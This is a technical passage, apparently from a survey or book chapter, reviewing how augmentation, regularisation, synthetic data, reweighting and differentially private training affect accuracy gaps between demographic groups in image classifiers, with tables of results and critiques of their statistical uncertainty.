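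| Dataset | Worse-off group, group-based choice | Gap, group-based choice | Worse-off group, choice by average | Gap, choice by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 → 83.89 | 6.76 → 6.80 | 83.69 → 83.89 | 6.90 → 6.82 |
| UTKFace | 91.78 → 92.19 | 2.26 → 2.34 | 91.68 → 92.17 | 2.58 → 2.64 |
| FairFace | 66.34 → 67.69 | 0.87 → 1.44 | 66.34 → 67.70 | 0.87 → 1.70 |
| Facet | 64.25 → 64.94 | 4.31 → 3.78 | 64.16 → 64.55 | 4.89 → 4.46 |
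| HAM10000 | 84.67 → 84.67 | 4.11 → 4.99 | 83.61 → 85.33 | 5.30 → 4.63 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 88.39 → 90.15 | 2.92 → 2.51 | 88.46 → 90.13 | 3.01 → 2.52 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 → 84.52 | 2.87 → 3.14 | 84.20 → 85.60 | 2.87 → 3.76 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that RandAugment improves fairness without harm. Under the group-based choice, the claim of no harm holds, because the worse-off group gained on six datasets and stayed level on HAM10000. But the gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets, including FairFace, where the worse-off group gained about 1.4 points and the better-off group about 1.9. This counts as amplification if "more biased" means a wider gap, but not if it means that a group ended up worse off.

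However, the wider gaps may not be real. Tan and colleagues averaged five runs, and on FairFace the gap had a standard deviation of 0.5 points under ordinary training and 0.6 with RandAugment. A difference of 0.57 points between two such averages could easily be due to chance. On HAM10000, the standard deviations were 2.1 and 3.7 points, much larger than the increase of 0.88. The HAM10000 test set has only about 1,000 images, about 140 of them malignant. The other three increases were below 0.3 points.

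Most of the gains for the worse-off group are also uncertain on individual datasets. The exceptions are FairFace and Fitzpatrick17k, where the gains were large compared with the variation between runs.

The models chosen by average accuracy provide better evidence, because both kinds of training used the same selection rule, which is also the one most engineers use. With these models, RandAugment helped the worse-off group on all seven datasets. If RandAugment made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 128 tries. The gap between groups widened on three datasets and narrowed on four.

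With ordinary training, choosing models by group accuracy instead of overall accuracy changed the worse-off group's accuracy by 0.1 points or less on six datasets and raised it by about 1 point on HAM10000. With RandAugment, preferring models with small gaps between groups lowered that group's accuracy on HAM10000 and Waterbirds, compared with choosing the most accurate model.

As with the colour-skewed pictures, a classifier can depend strongly on the group even when the accuracy gap between groups is small. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier differed by only 2.9 points between the two backgrounds. Within each kind of bird, though, it differed between backgrounds by about 33 points on average. The classifier did well on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and these advantages nearly cancelled out when both kinds of bird were counted together. The earlier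 studies of Waterbirds reported much lower worst-group accuracy because they defined groups by both bird and background.

On CelebA, the same comparison gives an average difference of 18 points between women and men with the same kind of hair, with or without RandAugment. On all four datasets of faces and people, RandAugment changed this difference by about 0.2 points or less. It also hardly changed how often the classifier marked women and men as having wavy hair, and the two rates differed by about 33 points either way. RandAugment made the classifier slightly more accurate on CelebA without noticeably changing the link between its predictions and sex.

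### Weight decay, step rules and batch size

Tan and colleagues also compared ordinary training with and without L2 weight decay. They report that weight decay changed the fairness measures by less than 0.5 points in most cases. This was true in 21 of their 28 comparisons (four measures on each of seven datasets). The change was above 0.5 points for all four measures on Waterbirds, two on HAM10000 and one on UTKFace.

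Weight decay narrowed the gap on five datasets and widened it on FairFace and HAM10000. The researchers tuned its strength only up to λ = 0.01, and the penalties that greatly reduced accuracy on waterbirds on land in the group DRO study were far stronger. The two sets of results are compatible because weight decay has little effect on group gaps at the usual strength but can have a large effect when it is extreme.

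L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the parameters instead of their squares, which pushes many of them to zero. Tan and colleagues warn that L1 can widen disparities. On Fitzpatrick17k, the gap between groups was 4.7 points with L1 and 2.9 with L2, but the variation between runs was large enough to explain the difference. L1's lower performance was much clearer, with an AUC of 79.8% for the worse-off group, compared with 88.4% with L2.

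On Waterbirds, L1 gave a smaller gap between groups than L2 (1.3 points compared with 2.9), but the gap alone is misleading because L1 was less accurate for both groups. The worse-off group's accuracy was 76.8% with L1 and 84.2% with L2, and the difference was even larger for the better-off group.

Other training choices, such as the optimiser, mattered more than L2. The optimiser is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to update the parameters. On FairFace, the gap was 1.9 points with the simplest optimiser and 0.6 with AdamW, another common one. This 1.3-point difference is about twice the increase that came with RandAugment.

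Batch size, which Hassanpour and colleagues included among their techniques, had little effect. Tan and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 1,024 on CelebA, and the accuracy gap between women and men stayed between 6.7 and 7.0 points. Changing the batch size does not seem to add bias once a pretrained network has learned its task. This supports the suspicion that some of the bias in the stepwise experiments on CIFAR-10S came from a weak classifier getting better at its task.

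In theory, weight decay does the most harm when a small group depends on features that few training images contain. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues used real medical images to test how much a group's share of the training data matters. They removed more and more of the disadvantaged group's images, then measured the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

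| Change to the disadvantaged group's training data | Difference on Fitzpatrick17k | Difference on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 1 point |
| All its images removed | 11 | 6 |
| A fifth of its positive cases relabelled as negative | 16 | 9 |
| All its positive cases relabelled as negative | 28 | 48 |

On Fitzpatrick17k, even removing the whole group increased the difference by only 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The groups there probably share most of the features the classifier needs, so weight decay can suppress few features that only one group depends on. This explanation is an inference, because Ceccon and colleagues did not vary weight decay or augmentation. Their results also point to missed diagnoses in the training labels as a cause of bias, which neither technique is designed to correct. If doctors have missed more cases in one group, a classifier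 that generalises well from their labels will learn to miss such cases too.

### Mixup depends on the dataset

Mixup did less well than RandAugment. When Tan and colleagues used it to blend pictures from different groups, the worse-off group lost accuracy on four datasets and gained on three. On CelebA, that group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.7%, a clear loss given the small variation between runs, and the better-off group lost nearly as much. The classifier became less accurate for both sexes, but the difference in accuracy between women and men with the same kind of hair shrank from 18 points to 13.

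The effects are larger in tests where each group is a combination of label and attribute. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) compared mixup with ordinary training and with their own form of dropout. They took the scores for existing methods from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs for FairDropout, with the reported spread.

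| Method | CelebA, blond hair | MetaShift, cats and dogs | Waterbirds | MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% ± 4.7 | 82.1% ± 0.8 | 57.6% ± 0.8 | 68.6% ± 0.2 |
| Mixup | 57.8% ± 0.8 | 79.0% ± 0.8 | 77.5% ± 0.7 | 66.8% ± 0.6 |
| FairDropout | 75.6% ± 2.1 | 85.9% ± 1.1 | 77.8% ± 0.5 | 70.6% ± 0.6 |
| FairDropout, then a retrained final layer | 77.6% ± 1.1 | 87.7% ± 0.7 | 89.9% ± 0.3 | 70.3% ± 0.6 |

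Mixup raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 11 on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain is far larger than the spread in the results. The CelebA loss is less certain, because accuracy under ordinary training varied by several points and the worst group, blond men, is small. If blond men are as rare in the test images as in the training images, there are only about 170 of them, and 11 points is about 19 men.

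The chest X-ray groups combine race, sex and whether the image shows a disease. Mixup lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. This loss is small but probably real, since even the smallest group has 7,846 training images and the results varied little.

Nobody has established why mixup helps on Waterbirds and hurts on the other datasets, but Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on pictures of people. They recommend against using Waterbirds to judge fairness, because the link between a bird and an artificial background may be easier to break than a social disparity.

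The way researchers select models also affects these scores. In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues assumed that the groups were unknown and chose models by accuracy on the worst class. Blond people are the rarer class in CelebA, so this rule favours models that find more of them, including blond men. Ordinary training reached 69% on the worst group under this rule, but levelled off at about 45% in a separate run that Nanfack and Belilovsky tracked. Other settings may explain part of that difference, but it is twice as large as the loss from mixup. When a dataset's worst group is this small, the way researchers select a model can affect the score more than the technique does.

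### Confining memorised details to separate units

Unlike ordinary dropout, which picks new units at random for each training step, FairDropout uses example-tied dropout, in which each training image keeps the same set throughout. It divides the units of one layer into two kinds:

1. A shared part is active for every image.
2. The remaining units form a pool for memorising. Each training image gets a fixed random selection from this pool, and the other units in the pool are off whenever the network trains on that image.
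3. After training, the whole pool is switched off, and the network classifies new images with the shared part alone.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, 20% of them are shared, and each image is assigned 20% of the rest. Every image then uses the same 200 shared units and about 160 of the other 800. The network can store details that identify one portrait in that portrait's 160 units, while features common to many portraits are more useful in the shared units.

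Nanfack and Belilovsky designed the method after examining an ordinary network trained on CelebA. For each of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups, they removed the most important units one by one until the prediction changed. Predictions for blond men usually changed after fewer removals, which suggests that the network had memorised them with a few units. For about three quarters of the blond men, removing those units improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in the test set.

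The most direct evidence comes from a single network trained with FairDropout. Its worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the memorising units on and about 80% with them off. Both results are from the same trained network, so the difference must come from those units.

FairDropout had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on all four image datasets, although the spread of results makes its lead on CelebA uncertain. The comparison with other methods covers only worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't show whether other groups lost accuracy. Nanfack and Belilovsky also tuned the layer's position and the number of units to share, which gave their method more settings to adjust.

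These results are consistent with Feldman's argument for memorising, which applies only where memorising one image helps the network classify others like it. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that memorising can be useful on some datasets. A regulariser that limits memorising may therefore help or hurt a minority, depending on what the network would otherwise have memorised.

### Changing light and sharpness

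Augmentation can also imitate poor photographs. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained networks to recognise a person's sex and grouped the test images by demographic attributes and conditions such as lighting, image quality and glasses, so one group might be older Black people in dim, blurred photographs. On FairFace, low image quality was the most harmful single condition. ResNet-50 was 83.4% accurate on such images, compared with 92.8% overall.

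The researchers then added an augmentation that randomly changed an image's brightness, contrast and colour, blurred it, added noise and lowered its quality. They tested it on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Network | Dataset | Overall accuracy, before → after | Worst-group accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FairFace | 92.8% → 92.7% | 71.7% → 74.3% |
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace | 92.3% → 93.2% | 65.9% → 71.0% |
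| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 98.9% → 99.0% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 93.0% → 93.1% | 71.4% → 77.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 93.7% → 92.4% | 74.2% → 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 98.7% → 98.2% | 90.6% → 89.6% |

For the transformer, the augmentation helped the worst-performing group on FairFace and hurt it on UTKFace and CelebA. For ResNet-50, it helped that group on both FairFace and UTKFace and made no difference on CelebA. The harm on UTKFace therefore cannot be due to the dataset alone.

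The apparent harm may not be real. Aslam and colleagues trained each network once, with a single random seed. They excluded groups below an unstated minimum size, but the remaining groups may still have been small. ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on UTKFace was 65.91% before the augmentation and 70.97% after it, and the smallest groups that could produce these figures have 44 and 31 photographs respectively.

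In a group of 31 photographs, misclassifying one more lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the transformer lost on UTKFace. An accuracy of about 75% in a group this size has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so even the 6-point gain on FairFace could be due to chance.

The lowest score among many small groups can also be low by chance. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate for everyone and researchers test it on 100 groups of 31 photographs. The worst group will typically have about six errors, or 81% accuracy, by chance alone. Aslam and colleagues found larger gaps, of around 20 points, so some of the disparity is probably real. But the worst group may be a different one after augmentation, so tracking each group's accuracy over several training runs would better test whether augmentation helped the people in it.

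## Augmentation meant to rebalance groups

In the tests on face and skin images, RandAugment and mixup treated every group alike. Engineers can also use augmentation to address a known imbalance. They can add generated images of under-represented groups, or paste a misleading artefact into real images at random so that it stops predicting the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists related methods, such as putting objects on new backgrounds and painting over artefacts in medical images. Generated images have helped small groups when the generator was good, but hurt them when it had only a few dozen training images. Random insertion usually makes a classifier rely much less on the artefact, but sometimes makes it much less accurate.

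### A theorem on full balancing

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, November 2026) proves a condition under which balancing with generated data helps. It considers two groups and a yes-or-no label, which gives four cells. Full balancing adds generated examples until every cell is as large as the largest one. The paper measures fairness by equal opportunity, the part of equalised odds that concerns true positive rates. The gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates.

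Suppose a dataset has these scans:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Group B | 200 | 2,800 |

The odds of being sick are 0.4 in group A and 0.071 in group B, a ratio of 5.6. Suppose scans with a certain appearance have a 25% chance of showing disease, so a classifier labels them healthy, and half of the sick patients with such scans are in group B. Matching group A's odds means multiplying the number of sick patients in group B by 5.6. The number of sick patients with such scans then grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 3.3, which raises the chance of disease to 52%, so the classifier labels these scans sick. It finds more of group B's real cases but also raises more false alarms, which equal opportunity doesn't measure.

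The theorem bounds the improvement from below:

gap before − gap after ≥ K × (P + G + C) − M × √ε

The three terms in brackets are the gains from balance:

- P = log(1 + (R − 1)(s + κ)) comes from making the positive label equally common in both groups. R is the ratio of odds (5.6 above), s is group B's share of all positives, and κ measures how over-represented group B is among the positives that the classifier narrowly misses.
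- G = c × (a − ½) comes from making the groups equally large. Here a is group A's share of the data after the first step, and c measures how much a larger group B would raise the predicted chance of a positive label near the threshold.
- C = log(1/o) comes from making positives as common as negatives, where o is the odds of a positive label in group A.

K and M are positive constants that depend on how many examples lie near the threshold. The generator's error, ε, measures how much the generated examples differ from real ones, with more weight on cells that need more generated examples. Full balancing improves equal opportunity when the gain from balance exceeds the harm from generator error.

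The harm shrinks slowly as the generator improves, because cutting ε to a quarter only halves √ε. The error also tends to be largest for the groups that need the most generated data. In the example, the generator would produce 4,800 of the 5,000 sick patients in group B after learning from only 200 real ones.

The proof requires that positives are more common in group A than in group B but make up no more than half of group A, and that group B is over-represented among the narrowly missed positives. It covers ideal classifiers, and the version for trained ones adds terms for limited data and an imperfect model. If the downside exceeds the gain, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it doesn't imply harm either. Full balancing may not close the gap completely, and a classifier trained on the original data may still be more accurate for the original population.

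### Generated chest scans

Medical images provide the most direct test on groups of people. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (July 2026) trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest CT slices. They fine-tuned a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to follow a description of the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. The model produced 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses.

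The researchers scored the classifiers by the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. The last column gives the lowest score among the ten subgroups defined by sex and age.

| Training | Real slices | Mean score | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slices only | 58,499 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real and synthetic slices together | 40,000 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
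| Real and synthetic slices together | 500 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic slices first, then real ones | 585 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

With 40,000 real slices, the synthetic ones raised the worst subgroup's score from 0.17 to 0.31. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that synthetic slices harmed performance when there were only 500 real ones, but they compared this classifier with one that had 58,499 real slices. They didn't train a classifier on 500 real slices alone, which might have done even worse.

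The order of training mattered. When the network trained on real and synthetic slices together, the real ones made up about 1% of the data and could hardly correct what it learned from the generator's mistakes. Training on the synthetic slices first, and then on 585 real ones in smaller steps, more than tripled the worst subgroup's score.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold saving in real data, but that leaves out the 62,829 real slices they used to train the generator. They also appear, from their description of the data split, to have tested the classifiers on the same slices. The synthetic images may therefore have carried information about the test patients that the classifiers trained only on real slices lacked.

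A comparison within the study avoids much of this problem. The same generator also produced a larger set with the imbalances of the real data. Networks trained first on this set scored about 0.12 lower than those trained first on the balanced set, so the gain came partly from balance and not just from additional images. The balance may have been approximate, since a separate classifier recognised the intended age band in only about a third of the synthetic slices, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

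A generator trained on unbalanced data can itself work poorly for small groups. In the chest X-ray data used in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training images. The paper's generator learns the three attributes separately, so it can combine what it learned about older people, Asian people and women to generate images of older Asian women.

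The team withheld 16 combinations from training and asked two radiologists to rate the realism of generated images of them from 1 to 5. The new generator averaged 4.17, one that takes demographics from the text prompt averaged 2.36, and one that adjusts the training loss by group averaged 4.13. Real images averaged 4.92.

Classifiers that trained on the new generator's images before real ones usually did better on the weakest groups than those that started with the prompt-based generator's images. This held in 88% of comparisons for race, 84% for sex and 72% for age. Both sets of classifiers used generated images, so these figures don't show how much generated images help compared with using none. An earlier study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), did report higher accuracy for under-represented groups in tissue slides, chest X-rays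 and skin photographs when classifiers trained on generated images as well as real ones.

### Too few images to learn from

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, deliberately made the generator's task hard. They started with photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds and cut three breeds to 20 training images each and five to 50 each, leaving about 155 for each of the others. They added 500 images to each of the eight reduced breeds and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50.

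One generator was FastGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The other was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which the researchers fine-tuned for each breed. They also tried ordinary alterations such as rotation and blur. The gap is the difference in average accuracy between the other 29 breeds and the eight reduced ones, over three runs.

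| Added images | Accuracy on reduced breeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 12.8 points |
| Ordinary alterations | 79.1% | 14.8 |
| FastGAN | 77.8% | 15.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 11.1 |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 12.9 |

FastGAN widened the gap by about a fifth, and the increase was consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant. The improvement with Stable Diffusion was not statistically significant. In one run, FastGAN reduced accuracy on Birman cats from 47.5% to 30%, which means the classifier got about 12 of the roughly 40 test photographs right instead of about 19.

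Gupta and Brown attribute the loss to mode collapse, in which a generator produces many versions of a few images. They compared the features that a trained classifier extracted from real and generated images, and found that FastGAN's images of the breeds with 20 photographs formed tight clusters away from the real ones. The added images also made the reduced breeds more than three times as common as the others in training, which should have favoured them. Their accuracy still fell, so the harm from the poor images exceeded the benefit of the extra weight.

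Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast image collection, while FastGAN started from the 20 or 50 photographs of each breed, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion models are inherently better for this purpose. The researchers suggest that GAN images become harmful between 20 and 50 real images per class. They tested only those two sizes and always added 500 images, so the limit could differ with fewer added images.

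Generators can also copy spurious cues. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, counted artefacts in real and generated photographs. Black frames appeared in 25% of the real malignant images and 6% of the benign ones. A GAN trained on both classes produced them in 37% of malignant images and 8% of benign ones, where they were barely visible. Short hair, which was rare in the real photographs, almost disappeared from the generated ones.

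The researchers then trained classifiers with 15,000 generated malignant images and inserted frames into the 7,530 test images. On average, the frames changed 129 predictions for a classifier trained on real images, 223 with images from the GAN trained on both classes, and 59 with images from a GAN trained on malignant lesions alone. Both GANs had produced frames mostly on malignant lesions, so counting artefacts in generated images was not enough to predict their effect on the classifier. The result for the classifier trained on real images also depended heavily on which of five frames the researchers inserted.

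### Training on generated images again and again

As generated images spread, future generators will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. They trained a generator, added its images to the real ones, trained a new generator and new classifiers on the mixture, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. Unlike the other generators in this section, theirs was not meant to balance groups.

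On coloured handwritten digits, most classifiers became more accurate, and the bias from an initial link between colour and digit did not steadily grow. But accuracy on the worst subgroups varied by network. VGG-19, a large older design, improved on these subgroups when the colours were evenly spread at the start and got worse when they were not.

When CIFAR-100's classes were merged into 20 broader ones, one small network lost up to 20% of its accuracy over ten generations. The largest difference between subgroups still shrank in every network trained from scratch, but perhaps only because the better-off subgroups lost more accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.

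The third dataset consisted of ImageNet classes with strong links between object and background. Accuracy tended to fall over four generations, but masking the object lowered it by more than before, which suggests that the classifiers relied less on the background.

Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain the mixed results:

bias in the next generation = (1 − γ) × (1 + δ) × bias in this generation

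Here γ is the network's capacity to resist bias, and δ combines the bias in the dataset, the poor quality of the generated images and the generator's tendency to produce common kinds of image. If γ is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, bias falls by 12% per generation, reaching 28% of its initial level after ten. If δ is 0.4 instead, bias triples over ten generations. The researchers didn't estimate these quantities, so the formula describes what might happen but can't predict the outcome for a particular dataset.

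A later study of text found a worse outcome. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that demographic disparities widened in language models trained repeatedly on their own output, well before the usual measures of quality declined.

### Pasting artefacts into real images

Random insertion needs no generator. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) pasted black frames into random training photographs of skin lesions, regardless of the label. Before this, they had found frames in 5.2% of benign and 26% of malignant images. If half of all images receive a frame, about 53% of benign and 63% of malignant images have one. Frames are then only 1.2 times as common in malignant images, instead of five times, so they are of little use for diagnosis.

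The researchers did the same with ruler marks, and with glasses in a dataset of faces labelled by sex, where 11% of men and 1% of women wore them. They tested each classifier by inserting new examples of the artefact into every test image and counting how many predictions changed. The table shows the share of altered training images that worked best for each network. The F1 score, measured here on test images without inserted artefacts, combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found.

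| Artefact | Network | Training images altered | Changed predictions, before → after | F1 score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | DenseNet | 50% | 1,929 → 50 | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| Frame | EfficientNet | 25% | 504 → 187 | 86.6% → 83.2% |
| Frame | Vision transformer | 100% | 5,014 → 87 | 88.9% → 90.3% |
| Ruler | DenseNet | 25% | 142 → 77 | 89.6% → 89.8% |
| Ruler | EfficientNet | 100% | 173 → 93 | 87.9% → 88.6% |
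| Ruler | Vision transformer | 100% | 189 → 34 | 88.9% → 78.8% |
| Glasses | DenseNet | 25% | 908 → 236 | 96.9% → 97.0% |
| Glasses | EfficientNet | 75% | 801 → 237 | 96.4% → 96.7% |
| Glasses | Vision transformer | 100% | 262 → 145 | 97.7% → 97.3% |

The number of changed predictions fell by factors of about 2 to more than 50. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues call the increase in errors negligible, which is true of most rows. But the vision transformer lost 10 points when it was trained to ignore rulers, and EfficientNet lost over 13 points when every training image received a frame.

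Choosing the best share for each network also makes the method look better than it is. With rulers in 75% of training images, the transformer changed 290 predictions, compared with 189 without the method. The test measures reliance on one artefact, not accuracy gaps between groups of people. The two are connected for glasses, because most of the predictions that changed without the method went from "female" to "male", so women with glasses stood to benefit from it.

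The method works only for an artefact that engineers have identified and can paste convincingly. They don't need to know which training images already contain it, but they would need to know this for every image to balance the combinations of label and artefact.

### Generated images compared with reweighting

Reweighting is the simplest alternative to generating images. It is equivalent to copying the images of small groups, as *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) notes. Ma, Zhang and Zhang point out that adding generated images also has the same effect as reweighting if data is unlimited and the generator is perfect. Reweighting would therefore achieve the gain from balance in their theorem without generator error.

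Generated examples can still help when data are limited, because they add variety that copies lack. In one simulation using numerical data instead of images, Ma, Zhang and Zhang compared reweighting with SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones. They also tried using cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held back from training, to choose how many examples to add to each cell.

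| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Reweighting, full balance | 23.6 | 73.5% |
| SMOTE, full balance | 21.4 | 75.6% |
| Reweighting, chosen amounts | 16.7 | 73.1% |
| SMOTE, chosen amounts | 14.5 | 75.3% |

Tuning the weights narrowed the gap by about 7 points, while replacing reweighting with SMOTE, which generates new examples, narrowed it by about 2. An engineer with limited time would therefore have gained more from tuning the weights.

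*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) likewise splits the effect of augmentation into a change of weights and an error from imperfect synthetic examples. It finds that changing the weights can correct how a model ranks cases if the model is too simple to represent the true pattern. Otherwise, the main possible benefit is less random variation from limited data. In a small test on photographs of weld defects, *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found only minor differences in accuracy between weighting the loss, copying images and adding synthetic ones.

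A pretrained image generator has another advantage over reweighting, because it brings in knowledge from outside the dataset. This should matter most when a group has almost no images. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared four ways to generate images with Stable Diffusion:

1. Describe the group in a prompt, without further training.
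2. Fine-tune the model on images of each group with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.
3. Use DreamBooth, which teaches the model a new word that stands for the group's images.
4. Sort each group's images into clusters of similar pictures and apply DreamBooth to each cluster.

They trained a classifier on the same number of generated images for each group, then retrained only its final layer on the real data. They compared the results with those from group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original datasets and on versions in which 99.9% of the images follow the spurious link.

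| Method | Waterbirds, original / 99.9% | CelebA, original / 99.9% | UTKFace, original / 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% / 29.0% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 74.3% / 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 23.5% | 88.9% / 27.2% | 81.6% / 30.5% |
| Prompt only | 74.6% / 69.9% | 76.4% / 77.1% | 62.0% / 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% / 61.5% | 82.3% / 73.5% | 68.6% / 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% / 82.4% | 82.1% / 78.8% | 57.9% / 66.9% |
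| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |

On the original datasets, group DRO beat every method of generating images. On the extreme versions, it did worse than ordinary training, while all four generators did far better. If 99.9% of the images in a training set of 5,000 follow the link, only five contradict it, few enough for a large network to memorise. When Basu and colleagues pretrained on images from clustered DreamBooth and then fine-tuned with group DRO, worst-group accuracy on the extreme versions was 81.8% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Retraining the final layer instead gave higher accuracy on both, so most of the benefit probably came from the generated images.

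UTKFace was the exception. The task was to recognise a person's sex, and age was the misleading cue because most of the female faces were adults and most of the male faces were children. On the original data, three of the four generators gave lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. The clustered version produced more varied pictures and gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. The extreme version of the dataset left some groups out, so the fine-tuned generators had to produce them from pictures of other groups, and many of the results were irrelevant or unlike the real photographs. A plain prompt worked better on this version than any of the fine-tuned models.

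## Privacy noise, outlier removal and pruning

Some training choices can give a classifier less to learn from about a small group, whereas generated images give it more. Engineers may protect people's privacy by limiting how much each image can affect the network, delete the training images most exposed to privacy attacks, or prune the network by setting most of its parameters to zero. Private training has often reduced accuracy most for small groups, although networks with good pretraining largely avoided this on chest X-rays. Heavy pruning can exaggerate links between facial attributes and sex while average accuracy rises. The evidence on deleting images is weaker.

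### How private training works

A trained network can reveal whether a particular person's picture was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this risk. Take any two training sets that differ by one example, and any collection of models that training might produce. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

chance of a model in the collection from one set ≤ e^ε × (chance from the other set) + δ

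A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and researchers usually aim for a value below 10. The tiny allowance δ is often about one in 100,000. The standard way to train a network under this guarantee changes each update as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each image in the batch separately.
2. Clip it: if the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every parameter.
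4. Divide by the batch size and update the network.

Clipping caps the influence of any one image, and the noise hides what remains of it.

Clipping and noise can both hurt a small group. In ordinary training, an image that the network gets badly wrong tends to have a large gradient, which partly makes up for a group's small numbers. Clipping removes this advantage, so the group's few gradients add up to a small total, which the noise can obscure more easily than a large group's.

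### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the two steps separately on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit "8" from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Length of the average gradient for "8" |
|---|---|---|
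| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then a quick drop |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | Up to 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

Accuracy on the digit "2" fell only from 99% with neither step to 98% with both. The full method had an ε of about 6.

The small number of eights in each batch helps explain the result. A batch of 256 images contains about 2.3 eights and 28 of each common digit. Early in training without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for eights and less than 3 for the other digits. Multiplied by the number of images, the eights' total contribution to the update was about 28, at least a third of a common digit's. If clipping shrinks every gradient to length 1, the eights contribute at most 2.3, while a common digit can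 contribute up to 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any direction, so it distorts the eights' contribution far more.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that clipping gradients or adding noise does limited damage on its own, because long, unclipped gradients can outweigh the noise, and clipped gradients without noise can still adjust the parts of the network that other digits don't affect. When both steps were used, longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

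They found the same pattern when they trained a network to recognise sex from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. However, those faces came from a different dataset, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed. The test set had the same proportions, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces.

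Factors other than group size also mattered. On photographs of plants and animals, privately trained models did much worse on most small classes but still recognised reptiles well.

### Private and ordinary training on skewed colours

When Hassanpour and colleagues used all six generalisation techniques, the private models had skew scores 0.06 higher than the ordinary ones on both CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S. They were also less accurate, by about 21 points on CIFAR-10S and about 35 on CIFAR-100S.

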